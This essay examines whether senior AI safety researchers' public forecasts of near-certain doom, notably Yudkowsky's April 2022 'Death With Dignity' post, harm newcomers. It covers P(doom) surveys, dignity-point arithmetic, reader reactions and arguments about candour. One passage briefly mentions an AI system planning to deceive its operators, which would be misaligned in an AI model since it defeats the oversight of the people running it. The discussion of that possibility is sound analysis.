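# Whether senior researchers' public pessimism harms junior AI safety researchers

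## What is in dispute, and what would count as harm

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Its central technical problem is alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers or humanity intend. A few of the field's best-known members say publicly that alignment will almost certainly fail and that AI will then kill everyone. The argument over how such statements affect newcomers intensified in April 2022, after one of these pessimists published a widely read post. Critics say the statements demoralize newcomers, drive some away, silence others and push a few towards desperate schemes. Defenders reply that senior people owe their colleagues honest estimates and that hiding them does more damage.

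The central figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research and advocacy organization, and founded LessWrong, the online forum where much of the field has argued in public. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he rejects stating the risk as a percentage and prefers the flat claim in the title of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Roman Yampolskiy, another AI safety scientist, does give a percentage, which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports as 99.99%.

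The newcomers are students, trainees, early-career researchers and people still deciding whether to enter the field. They depend on senior figures for information, because the field is young and much of what beginners read or hear comes from prominent people's posts and talks. They also depend on senior figures for approval and jobs, since established people choose fellows, supervise projects and advise funders. "Senior" here describes anyone with standing in the field, whatever their job title, including a writer whom beginners trust.

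### P(doom) and its spread

Discussions of pessimism in AI safety usually start from P(doom), the probability a person assigns to advanced AI causing human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome. There are no past cases from which to calculate it. "Near-certain doom" here means a P(doom) of roughly 90% or more, or words to that effect.

Some people use "P(doom)" to mean the probability of literal extinction, as Axios points out, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 40%, and thinks one takeover in four would end in extinction, has a P(doom) of 40% under the broader definition and 10% under the narrower one.

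The time limit on a forecast also matters. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The article's summary says "this decade" instead, which would leave only about four years.

Some pessimistic claims are also conditional. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI said that superintelligent AI (AI far smarter than all humans) would go catastrophically wrong if humanity built it with current methods and current understanding. Someone could put the chance of catastrophe under those conditions at 95% and still think there is only a 60% chance that anyone builds such a system that way. Leaving other routes to disaster aside, that person's overall P(doom) is 0.95 × 0.60,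 or 57%. A student who remembers the 95% but forgets the condition ends up with a much more pessimistic belief than the speaker's.

Even with those cautions, prominent people's estimates vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gathers estimates from secondary lists: above 95% for Yudkowsky, above 80% for Dan Hendrycks, 50% for Holden Karnofsky, 46% for Paul Christiano and 20% for Yoshua Bengio. Hendrycks, Karnofsky and Christiano are well known in AI safety, and Bengio is one of the most cited computer scientists alive. An alignment researcher whose estimate is around 5% disputes Yudkowsky's case argument by argument in the essay *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. A beginner who wants to adopt an expert's estimate can therefore find one almost anywhere on the scale.

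In the newest poll of the safety field, from February 2026, the organizers of a small summit for leaders in existential-risk and AI safety work asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 people who let the organizers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The question does not mention AI, so the answers also cover causes such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic and only approximate P(doom). Some readers objected that the invitations favoured one circle within the field, which may have left out some of the strongest pessimists and some sceptics. Even so, near-certain doom appears to be a minority view among people who work on these risks.

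AI researchers as a whole give lower figures. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has polled them since 2016. Its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. The Hungarian outlet Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in leading AI venues, about 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after screening. The median answer to the general question about catastrophe was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

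*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording of that question from the 2023 round. It was about the chance of future progress in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". On TVW, Scher described the median answer as a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all", which leaves out disempowerment.

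A researcher's estimate of the probability of catastrophe is also weak evidence of what they worry about. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed a survey of 4,260 AI researchers from the summer of 2024. Asked an open question about what worried them most, only 3% of respondents named existential risk, while around 10% each named malicious use, misuse and misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all, arguing that this hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. The two surveys are compatible, though, because a researcher can put the probability of catastrophe at 10% and still worry mostly about misinformation.

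### Five things that "pessimism" can mean

A critic of a senior researcher's pessimism may object to the researcher's estimated probability of catastrophe, confidence in that estimate, judgment of other people's work, tone, or advice on what to do. These often appear together in one post, but each can easily occur without the others.

People who give the same probability of catastrophe can differ in how confident they are in it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of deep learning, agreed in 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not unreasonable. He added, as International Business Times reports, that nobody knows how to estimate it. In a remark quoted by Axios, he described giving such figures as "just making a wild guess". Another person could give the same 10% and defend it as a precise estimate. In practice, the two would differ in how much they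 changed their figure after reading one good paper.

A very high P(doom) is harder to separate from the speaker's confidence in his own reasoning than a moderate one. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 20% chance that his whole argument is mistaken, and that doom would still have a 10% probability if it were. Even if his argument, when sound, makes doom certain, his P(doom) cannot exceed 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.1), or 82%. To reach 90% on the same assumptions, he must put the chance of being wrong at about 11% or less. Someone who says doom is nearly certain is therefore also making a claim about his own reliability, which a beginner is poorly placed to check.

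A researcher's P(doom) is separate from their opinion of other people's work. A P(doom) of 95% does not imply that a student's project is worthless, because lowering it to 94.9% would be worth a great deal if everyone's life is at stake. Someone whose P(doom) is 20% may think that a popular research programme is a waste of time, and that opinion probably hurts a student whose thesis belongs to the programme more than a P(doom) estimate does.

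Tone can vary even when the estimates are nearly the same. Hubinger's figure for the coming decade is close to the one Hinton accepted, but Hubinger wrote "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", while Hinton said that we should obviously be cautious.

Advice varies too. Senior people with the same P(doom) could tell newcomers to work harder, to switch to politics, to look after themselves or to give up. Hubinger made his remark in support of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that the AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Hubinger shared Coxon's fear of extinction but kept working on alignment at Anthropic.

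The remedy depends on which of the five a critic has in mind. A researcher asked to soften their tone can still state their estimate publicly, but asking them to withhold the estimate is asking for concealment, which defenders of candour resist most. A critic who dislikes the tone may therefore have no disagreement with someone who defends stating the estimate.

### Four alleged harms

The most direct alleged harm is despair or lost motivation. A newcomer reads that the effort is hopeless, and then sleeps badly, works less or stops planning for the future. This can happen to someone who never leaves the field. Such despair should be distinguished from ordinary fear, which may be a fitting response to a real danger and which motivates some people to work.

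AI safety loses out when someone who would have done useful work leaves the field or never enters it, and attendees of the February 2026 summit broadly agreed that the field is shorter of talent than of money. But a departure is not always a harm, since someone who moves from technical research to policy after concluding that policy has better odds may have made a good decision. People who never enter are much harder to count than people who leave, because they appear on no staff list. Any count of losses also has to be set against the newcomers who joined because a grim warning convinced them that the problem was urgent.

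The next alleged harm is self-censorship and deference. Self-censorship is withholding a view or an idea for fear of how others will receive it. Deference is adopting someone's conclusion because of who they are, without checking their reasons. A student might have a hopeful research idea and never post it because she expects a famous pessimist to call it naive. Or she might start saying "95%" because Yudkowsky does. She may feel fine in both cases, but the field's thinking suffers, because ten people who copy one estimate add no evidence to it, and nobody can test an idea that was never posted.

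The last allegation is that pessimism encourages desperate gambles. Someone who believes doom is nearly certain might defend a risky or unethical plan, even one with a small chance of success and terrible side effects, on the ground that everything is lost otherwise. The victims may be outsiders who never read the post. This harm would also be rare and severe, whereas despair would be common and mostly private, so a survey of newcomers' moods could miss it completely.

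### What would show that a statement caused the harm

Suppose a newcomer reads a grim post, feels awful and leaves the field. To show that the post caused this, one has to compare what happened with what the same newcomer would have felt and done after learning the same facts from a calmer source. The harm done by the senior researcher's way of presenting the facts is how much better the newcomer would have felt, or how much longer they would have stayed, in the second case, so there is no harm if they would have felt just as bad and left just as soon.

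The calmer source has to convey the same facts, including that a well-informed person puts the probability of doom at 95%. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of how the news is delivered with the effect of the news itself. Comparing the statement with silence instead shows whether the newcomer would have been better off not knowing. The two comparisons can give opposite results. A harsh post might leave a student worse off than a gentle one would but better off than hearing nothing, for instance if it kept the student from building a career on a false hope.

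Nobody can observe how the same person would have fared both with and without exposure to pessimism, so the evidence has to come from comparing groups. The cleanest design would randomly assign newcomers to a grim or a calm version of the same material and follow them for months. Comparing people who read grim posts with people who don't is much weaker, because readers choose what they read. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* illustrates a similar selection effect. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience's average estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in the 2023 survey. The two groups answered slightly different questions more than two years apart, but much of the gap probably reflects who chooses to attend such an event. Anyone who surveyed the audience only afterwards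 might have wrongly attributed its existing pessimism to the speakers.

An invented case shows how many explanations there can be for someone leaving the field. A computer science student spends a summer learning alignment methods. She then reads a post in which a researcher she admires writes that the field has no real chance. She stops working on her fellowship application, and by spring she has a job at a logistics firm. She tells friends that the post made her give up.

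She may be right that the post made her leave, but its arguments might have persuaded her just as well in a dry textbook. Two programmes had already turned her down, which can happen to beginners even in a field short of experienced people. She had been depressed the winter before, which could explain both why she left and why she was reading grim posts late at night. The ordinary press was reporting AI resignations and warnings of extinction that month, so she would have met the same claim without opening the forum. Her own account is evidence, but people often attribute a decision to the most vivid event just before it.

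Several of these causes could have worked together. If the rejections would have pushed her out by summer anyway, the post deprived the field of a few months of her work. If she would have applied again after hearing the same estimate from a patient supervisor, the post may have ended her career in the field.

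## The "Death With Dignity" post of April 2022

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post whose title announced a new MIRI strategy called "Death With Dignity". He began by saying it was now obvious that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard. Since survival was unattainable, he wrote, people working on the problem should try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Readers left more than 500 comments, many about whether such a message motivates or demoralizes people.

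Yudkowsky made both a forecast and a proposal about motivation. People find it hard to keep going when their best efforts barely change the outcome. If the chance of survival is tiny, he wrote, a project that doubles it only moves it "from 0% to 0%", because both numbers round to zero. A researcher who judges her work by whether the world will survive is then likely to feel that it is worthless. Yudkowsky suggested that she judge it by something she could still achieve.

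Yudkowsky gave the example of Chris Olah, who tries to work out what happens inside neural networks. He expected that Olah's work would, at best, let somebody at an AI company give a very speculative warning that a system might be planning to deceive its operators, and that managers would then find reasons to carry on. He still thought it more dignified for humanity to die after a warning, and more dignified to have tried and failed to produce one than never to have tried. He took the same view of MIRI's own failure to solve alignment, since somebody had to make a serious attempt in case that was enough to solve it.

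Yudkowsky defined dignity as humanity's log odds of survival, so an act is dignified if it makes survival more likely. In a question-and-answer section, he imagined a reader asking whether dying with dignity meant accepting death and not fighting a hopeless battle. He replied, "Don't be ridiculous," because giving up would not improve the odds. He also rejected lying to keep people's spirits up and betting everything on a far-fetched scheme, and he told readers who needed a breakdown to have it in private or with a trusted friend.

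The one hope Yudkowsky allowed was that he might be wrong about something fundamental in a way that made the problem easier. People who had kept working would then be in a position to benefit. He told readers not to set their hearts on this, but to take their satisfaction from the dignity, which they could be sure of getting.

### The arithmetic of dignity points

The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. If the probability is *p*, the log odds in base 2 are

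log₂ ( *p* / (1 − *p*) ).

A project that raises humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% almost exactly doubles the odds, from 1:999 to 1:499, so it earns about one bit of dignity. A project that raises the chance from 50% to 66.7% also doubles the odds, from 1:1 to 2:1, and earns one bit too. But the second project adds 16.7 percentage points to the chance of survival, 167 times as much as the 0.1 points added by the first.

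Counting the first project as equal to the second makes more sense if many other projects will follow. Starting from 0.1%, five gains of one bit each raise the chance of survival to about 3.1%, and five more raise it to about 50.6%. Without one of those ten gains, the chance would reach only about 33.9%. The first project, which seemed to add only a tenth of a point, therefore adds nearly 17 points to the final chance. A researcher who expects others to keep contributing has a good reason to count bits.

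Yudkowsky did not expect them to contribute enough. He predicted that a handful of projects would add a few bits, that more bad news would make the situation worse, and that everyone would then die. Under that forecast, humanity never reaches the point where another bit would greatly raise its chance of survival, so the early bits are worth about as little as they seem.

One commenter pointed out that maximizing dignity can also mean choosing the wrong plan. Suppose a risky plan has an even chance of leaving humanity with a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, while a safe plan gives 0.5% for certain. The risky plan gives a better chance of survival, 0.55% on average. But its log odds average about −8.3 bits, against −7.6 for the safe plan, so someone maximizing dignity points would choose the safe plan. Someone replied that dignity is a short-term guide, and that over the long run one should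 still aim for the highest probability of survival. On this view, thinking in bits makes sense when the probability of survival is very low, just as a gambler who expects many more bets does well to think in fractions of her bankroll.

Paul Christiano disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its wording, but he liked the measure because it lets optimists and pessimists agree about the value of a piece of work. He imagined a major theoretical advance that cut his own estimate of doom from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Measured in percentage points, the advance is ten times as valuable to Christiano as to Yudkowsky. In log odds, it is worth about 1.2 bits to Christiano and 1.0 to Yudkowsky. This is probably the measure's most useful feature for a junior researcher, because she can ask a pessimistic supervisor how much her project would help and get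 an answer that doesn't mostly reflect his overall pessimism.

But she can't use that answer to decide what to do with her life, because log odds don't measure how much good the work would do compared with the alternatives. Ordinary expected value may be encouraging enough. With about eight billion people alive, raising the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points would save eight million lives on average, and a researcher responsible for a thousandth of that gain could claim credit for 8,000. She doesn't need dignity points to show that this is worth a career, though they might help her feel that it is.

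The reason to keep working weakens if the probability of success is small enough. One commenter argued that sacrificing a large part of one's life for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is a mistake that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. The commenter suggested a threshold of roughly one in a thousand, and dropped the objection for anyone who thought success was more than 1% likely. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, answered that the odds would have to be far worse than he thought realistic before giving up made sense. He also said he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's estimate of success were as low as one in a billion. Yudkowsky had written only "0%", so readers couldn't tell whether his estimate was above or below the commenter's threshold.

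Even Yudkowsky did not pace his work by dignity points alone. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, had partly burned himself out, and was now taking some time off and trying a little less hard. He explained that effort matters more at times when it changes the probability of survival most. Doubling the odds of survival adds 16.7 percentage points when the probability is 50%, but only about 0.1 when it is 0.1%. A junior researcher who followed his example instead of his definition of dignity might reasonably conclude that she should ease off too.

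### Which parts were a joke

The post's date, April 1, confused people. At the end, an imagined reader asks whether it is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" but adds that it is a preview of what he might need to say later if things really got that desperate.

Bensinger settled the question in the comments, in a reply that he said Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another senior figure at MIRI, had endorsed. As far as he knew, only the title and that last answer were jokes. The title was a joke because "death with dignity" sounds comical as an organization's strategy and isn't really a strategy. He said Yudkowsky did feel that pessimistic, had found the dignity framing fairly motivating, and was sincerely recommending it to others who shared his pessimism.

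In another comment, Bensinger called the title a mistake because it led people to expect a joke when the post was basically serious. He thought the line about a preview was also a mistake because it sounded too plausible. One critic objected to a writer with Yudkowsky's authority blurring sarcasm and sincerity on such a subject. The critic had heard from three people who lost most of a day or more trying to get the post out of their heads.

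The title probably did more harm than the closing line. A newcomer who found the post through a web search guessed that most visitors from elsewhere would read only the title or the summary. To most people, "dying with dignity" suggests a terminal patient who stops treatment and accepts death. The title was one of the two parts Yudkowsky didn't mean seriously, and anyone who read only that would have come away with roughly the opposite of his advice.

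### How readers said it affected them

The best-known objection came from a commenter called AI_WAIFU, who opened with an expletive and said that, whatever the odds, trying to help humanity die with dignity was emotionally "tantamount to giving up". AI_WAIFU expected to fight much less hard for dignity than for a future worth wanting, suspected the same was true of others, and predicted that the post would push people towards "ineffective doomerism". AI_WAIFU ended by promising to make a plan and get to work.

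AI_WAIFU never disputed Yudkowsky's estimate. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues liked both the comment and the post. He read the comment as a claim about which attitude keeps people clear-headed and motivated, and thought AI_WAIFU was guarding against losing motivation and Yudkowsky against losing touch with reality. He advised people to try both attitudes and keep whichever worked for them, and he would not have recommended Yudkowsky's to everyone.

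Other readers also reported distress. One said the post had "literally brought me to tears" and asked how to cope with the idea that humanity is doomed. The same person guessed that somewhere between 10% and 40% of AI researchers were "hurt pretty badly" by such thoughts, but admitted to not knowing much about researchers' states of mind. Because the figure is one upset reader's guess, it is not a reliable estimate of how common the harm is. Another reader, told that facing reality needn't mean feeling terrible, replied that for some people it does, and went off to drink. A third found the post extremely depressing and wondered whether to give up on everything except pleasure.

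Some people agreed with the critics that the post would harm others but still wanted Yudkowsky to publish it. A commenter with experience in public relations predicted that it would strongly demotivate some people, cause psychological harm to some, and make it harder to work with outsiders. The commenter thought the value of people honestly stating their beliefs outweighed all of these harms.

The post had the opposite effect on other people. One reader said that the post, along with a technical report whose alignment plan seemed unworkable, had shown that nobody knew what to do and "finally convinced me to try to solve alignment". Two more agreed, one of whom was reorganizing their life as a result, while the other had decided not to leave the problem to the experts. All three seem to have been motivated by learning that the experts did not have the problem under control. A milder post might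 have left them thinking that they weren't needed.

It is unclear how much work came of these resolutions. The first reader, when asked about their plans, said they would spend four days thinking about alignment later that month and then probably continue it as a hobby, because they lived in Europe and knew of no alignment organizations there. Other commenters pointed them to courses and career advice.

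The clearest account of the field losing potential researchers came from a computer science student at MIT who was choosing a career along with two friends. The student wrote that the post had by itself convinced two of the three, including the student, not to work on AI or alignment. They reasoned that trying was hopeless if an expert like Yudkowsky was right, so their only hope was that he was wrong and the problem was easy or not real, and they saw no point in joining the field in either case.

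Bensinger replied that a low chance of success can still be worth pursuing. Christiano told the student that many people in the field considered Yudkowsky wildly overconfident, and that anyone interested in safety mainly out of deference to him should stop deferring and work out for themselves how to help. The student had treated one man's opinion as the field's. But it isn't clear that AI safety lost anyone, because the student later said that their interest in AI came from wanting to cure ageing, and that they were still choosing between a master's degree in AI and a cryptocurrency startup.

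### What a comment thread can show

These comments show that the post badly upset some people and moved others to act, at least for a while, but they don't show which reaction was more common. Readers who gave up on the field had little reason to comment, as did those who were unmoved. Those who did comment were mostly attached enough to LessWrong to argue there, and their peers might have thought less of them for quitting, so the commenters probably seem more resolute than the readership was. But distressed readers were also more likely to comment than unmoved ones, which would make distress look more common than it was.

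We can't tell from the post's upvotes whether it made readers work harder. When a reader who disliked the post asked why so many people had voted for it, several said they valued frank talk. One would have preferred to give Yudkowsky a hug, and another put humanity's chance of success at about 30% but thought people should share their beliefs openly.

Most of the comments also record what people felt within days of reading. A year or more later, one commenter who had occasionally talked to newcomers wrote that they wouldn't be surprised if most people who entered alignment between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of this post. Many newcomers had apparently said they hadn't realized how dire things were, or had assumed MIRI was dealing with it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought "most" was quite unlikely. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wouldn't commit to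 "most" either, but he had heard the same story very often from newcomers and knew of no post they cited more.

Habryka's report is better evidence than the promises people made in April 2022, because he was talking to people who had actually joined the field. It makes it hard to maintain that the post only drove people away. But the report is second-hand, and Habryka's work brings him into contact with people who joined, not those who stayed away. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 may also have led some people to join, since plenty of people who had never heard of Yudkowsky started to worry about AI that winter.

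### Did the framing do the damage?

AI_WAIFU's objection suggests the easy remedy of keeping the estimate and changing the word. Another commenter proposed replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout, and thought the post would then motivate people better and be just as accurate, except perhaps about Yudkowsky's mood. Jeffrey Ladish also tried to find better words for the same odds with "play to your outs", a card player's phrase for planning around the few draws that can still win.

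A nearly ideal test of whether the news or its delivery does the harm would be to change one word of the post and leave the rest alone, but nobody ran it. A rougher check is to look at what the people who were hurt complained about, which was mostly the news. The reader in tears was struggling with the idea that humanity is doomed. The one who went drinking had just been told by someone they regarded as the hero of the story that there was no hope. The MIT student's reasoning would have been the same if the post had been about heroism. The reader who thought of living for pleasure did scorn "dying with dignity" as a goal, but because they thought nobody is motivated by a task they are doomed to fail.

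The people who blamed the word "dignity" were mostly predicting its effect on others, or saying what would motivate them better. AI_WAIFU disliked the framing intensely but came away determined to work. The thread therefore gives little support to the claim that the word caused most of the harm. It probably caused some, since some readers presumably felt worse for being told to aim at a good death, but a heroic version would still have included the prediction that they were almost certainly going to die.

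Besides the word and the estimate, Yudkowsky's habit of rounding down to zero may also have been to blame. He wrote that survival was "unattainable" and that its probability was 0%, although dignity points make sense only if the probability is above zero, since doubling odds of zero changes nothing. He could have written "very unlikely" and given a rough number while keeping both his pessimism and the word "dignity". The MIT student's argument depended on treating a small chance as no chance, and Bensinger had to correct it in the comments. It's hard to know how much a number would have helped. A reader who trusts Yudkowsky might find 0.5% just as crushing as 0%, but she would know he wasn't saying that her work could not matter.

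"Heroism" also has a drawback, because it encourages people to picture themselves winning. Yudkowsky chose "dignity" partly to stop them depending on that picture. Some readers were grateful, and one felt calmer after reading the post. Another said that giving up the need to believe in success was like falling out of an illusion, and that life was more joyful without it. A third thought it more motivating to be responsible for their own conduct than for saving the world, because their conduct was within their control. Readers like these might have done worse with an appeal to heroism, especially as the bad news continued.

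A later commenter who campaigned on climate change wrote that despair had become so severe among activists in the movement that they treated it as one of the main threats to their work. They responded by running training sessions and asking each member which useful tasks gave them energy and which wore them out. In the commenter's experience this was working, and people did not need optimism to keep going. This is one campaigner's account of one movement, but a grim public post can't give this kind of help by itself, because someone has to talk with the person who read it.

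## The argument that colleagues are owed honest estimates

One critic of the April 2022 post complained that readers couldn't tell how much of it was a joke, and mentioned the confusion and concern it had caused. Bensinger took this as support for a rule that people should meet a much higher standard before voicing a high P(doom) than a low one. He rejected the rule, writing that high and low estimates are both factual claims, so an ideal reasoner would scrutinize optimists and pessimists about equally. He agreed that some norms should govern how people share such views, but he saw no reason to make them stricter for pessimists and worried that people with alarming views would censor themselves.

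The critic replied that they hadn't asked for that rule. They objected that Yudkowsky kept giving an extreme probability of doom without explaining his reasoning or what had changed his mind. Other people, they added, had been more bothered that he seemed to think most other approaches to alignment would fail too. He hadn't said what he wanted other researchers to do, if not give up or come and work for MIRI, and the critic wrote that this had left some people feeling "hung out to dry".

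Bensinger then offered his own suggestions, which were to try new approaches to alignment, make AI systems easier to interpret, resolve the field's major disagreements, and build teams that could exploit an unexpected breakthrough. Without such a list, a student given an estimate would have learned how worried to be but not what to do.

Bensinger's equal standard is hard to fault as a rule about evidence, and it requires more of pessimists than it first seems to. A P(doom) of 99% and a P(doom) of 1% are equally far from an even chance, at about 6.6 bits of log odds each. So someone who is almost sure that AI will kill everyone owes as much argument as someone who is almost sure it won't, and both owe more than someone who says 50%. The critic was asking Yudkowsky for that argument, so the two disagreed less than they seemed to.

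A sceptic could object that an even chance is the wrong starting point, because humanity has survived every technology so far and a high estimate therefore needs more evidence than a low one. Pessimists answer that no earlier technology was smarter than the people who built it. Whether the record of earlier technologies applies to AI is part of the dispute, and a rule that held pessimists to a higher standard would settle it in the sceptics' favour in advance.

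### What newcomers need before they choose

The simplest argument for candour is that newcomers are making decisions that commit them for years. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI reported that it had polled most of its researchers the previous autumn. Their median forecast put artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans in all areas, nine years away, and the mean was 14.6 years. A student who started a five-year doctorate that autumn and then spent a few years as a postdoctoral researcher would begin independent work at about the median date. Even if she disagreed with the forecast, she would want to know about it before enrolling.

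MIRI also announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It had become more pessimistic that technical work would succeed in time unless governments slowed AI development. A senior researcher who believed this but kept recruiting students into technical work without telling them would be leading them to spend their twenties on a plan he privately no longer considered the priority. The update included a dissent from Lisa Thiergart, a colleague who thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer term. Students who read it saw both MIRI's pessimism and a reason to doubt its change in priorities.

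In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill discussed a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If the danger is uncertain, Mill thought, we should warn the man but not hold him back, because only he can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. By the same reasoning, a senior researcher who hides a grim estimate to keep a student in the field, or exaggerates the danger to frighten her into policy work, makes the student's choice for her. Mill made an exception for people too agitated to think clearly, which might justify waiting to tell a student who is having a breakdown, but not keeping the estimate from everyone else.

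The career argument doesn't show that an estimate of humanity's chances is enough. The MIT student who gave up on alignment in April 2022 knew Yudkowsky's view of those chances and drew a poor conclusion from it. To choose well, the student also needed to know how much different kinds of work might help and how many experts disagreed with Yudkowsky.

### Why not lie to keep people's spirits up?

In the April post, Yudkowsky imagined a reader asking whether to pretend that everything was fine. He replied that if everyone was going to die anyway, he might as well speak plainly. When the reader pressed him for a reason based on consequences, he answered that if good people lied, their words would no longer carry information, and they could no longer coordinate with anyone. If a real chance of survival appeared and everyone had to act on it quickly, people who had been told comforting lies would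 have no reason to believe the liars.

Reassurance is less informative when it might be insincere. Suppose a student thinks her supervisor is equally likely to be privately hopeful or privately in despair. If he always tells the truth and says "we have a good chance", she can conclude that he is hopeful. But if she knows he would also say it four times out of five when in despair, the probability that he is hopeful is only 1 / (1 + 0.8), or about 56%, barely above the 50% she started with.

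Honest optimists also lose credibility once students suspect that senior researchers shade the truth for morale, because students can't tell whether an estimate like Christiano's is sincere or meant to be kind. The philosopher Sissela Bok argued in *Lying* (1978) that people who lie for others' benefit tend to overlook such harms because they see the lie from their own perspective, not that of the people they deceive.

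Yudkowsky also argued that breaking one's ethics makes no sense when it won't save the world anyway. This argument works only for someone about as pessimistic as he is. A researcher with a P(doom) of 30% may think that better morale could prevent catastrophe, so she has something to gain from a lie. Her reason to be honest has to be the argument about trust, which doesn't depend on her P(doom).

Vaniver, another LessWrong commenter, argued that telling people alignment is easy may attract researchers, but it also persuades AI developers and their supporters that building AI is fine because someone else is handling the dangerous part. Another commenter objected that many people who call alignment easy believe it and so aren't lying. Vaniver replied that he had meant people who deliberately understate the difficulty, so his argument gives sincere optimists no reason to keep quiet.

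Reassurance can also deter the recruits it is meant to attract. The readers who took up alignment after the April post did so because they discovered that the experts didn't have the problem under control. But grim statements also reach people they weren't meant for. One commenter's brother decided not to worry about AI because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist with a "culty" air. That is a reason to present a grim view carefully, and perhaps to have someone else present it, but it doesn't make it any safer to reassure people with a lie.

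### What a newcomer hears when some people keep quiet

Newcomers can end up badly misinformed even if nobody lies. LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* defines the term as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates the problem with a coin that is equally likely to be biased two-thirds towards heads or two-thirds towards tails. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The listener must then estimate how likely it is that the coin favours heads.

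The answer depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If he picked those three before flipping, each head doubles the odds, which gives 8 to 1, or 89%. If he reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability falls to about 6%. If he reports three heads whenever he has at least three, it is about 59%, because even a coin that favours tails usually lands heads at least three times in ten flips. The report is true in all three cases, but a listener who ignores how he chose the flips can still be badly wrong.

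Suppose five senior researchers have a P(doom) of 10% and five have a P(doom) of 90%, for a mean of 50%. If four of the pessimists keep quiet to protect morale, a newcomer hears five estimates of 10% and one of 90%, with a mean of 23%. If four of the optimists keep quiet instead, perhaps because they fear looking naive, she hears a mean of 77%. In each case, the silence shifts the mean she hears by 27 percentage points.

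Besides an accurate mean, she loses evidence of how divided the field is. If all ten spoke, she would see an even split and would probably look into why. When she hears only one pessimist among six speakers, he looks like a crank, and she may ignore his reasons as well as his estimate. A lone optimist has the same problem in the opposite case.

Repetition can do some of the same damage even when everyone speaks. Suppose all ten give their estimates once, but one pessimist, a prolific writer, repeats his nine more times. A newcomer who averages every estimate she reads gets 69%.

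Critics who want pessimists to speak less should expect newcomers to become too optimistic, unless something else is already making them too pessimistic. Pessimists can also mislead newcomers. If they ridicule every hopeful estimate, some optimists will stop giving theirs, and newcomers will think the field is more despairing than it is. Anyone who uses Bensinger's equal standard to defend Yudkowsky's right to speak has the same reason to want optimists to speak up.

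Audiences seem to differ in which views they don't hear. Only a minority in the field appear to think doom is nearly certain, but that minority includes some of the field's most widely read writers. The MIT student, who had taken Yudkowsky's opinion for the field's, hadn't heard the moderate views.

Leahy and Gabe want governments and companies to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence. In *lying is cowardice not strategy*, they complained that many people in AI safety privately agreed with them but publicly promoted milder measures for fear of losing influence. As a result, they wrote, people had often told them that theirs was a minority voice. If their account is right, a politician would hear too little pessimism about AI while a student on LessWrong might hear too much.

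The listener can correct for the missing estimates if she knows how many people there are and why some are silent. When she hears a mean of 23%, she could add back four missing estimates of 90% and recover the mean of 50%. But if she knows only that four people haven't spoken, she can't tell which way to adjust.

A suspicious listener may even lose confidence in the view a speaker is promoting. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, an essay on Gwern.net, treats arguments as data points and assumes that the listener allows for the ones the speaker left out. It concludes that offering someone less than the best arguments for a view can reasonably lower their confidence in it. In a comment under his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky described a listener whose confidence rises while a one-sided advocate keeps producing points and drops sharply when he stops, because she learns that he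 has no more. A senior researcher who tries to cheer up a student with two weak reasons for hope may therefore leave her gloomier than before.

Yudkowsky also warned against using this as an excuse to dismiss any argument one dislikes. Someone annoyed by an opposing argument probably already knows their own side's strongest arguments, so they can't assume that favourable evidence they haven't seen will cancel it out.

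### Does honesty require volunteering an estimate?

The arguments against lying don't by themselves show that a senior researcher must announce his P(doom). Suppose a student asks her supervisor, whose P(doom) is 90%, whether her project is worth doing. He could lie and say he thinks it will save the world. He could praise the design of her experiment, hoping she will take this as a yes. He could decline to discuss the larger question. Or he could have told her his estimate and his reasons before she asked.

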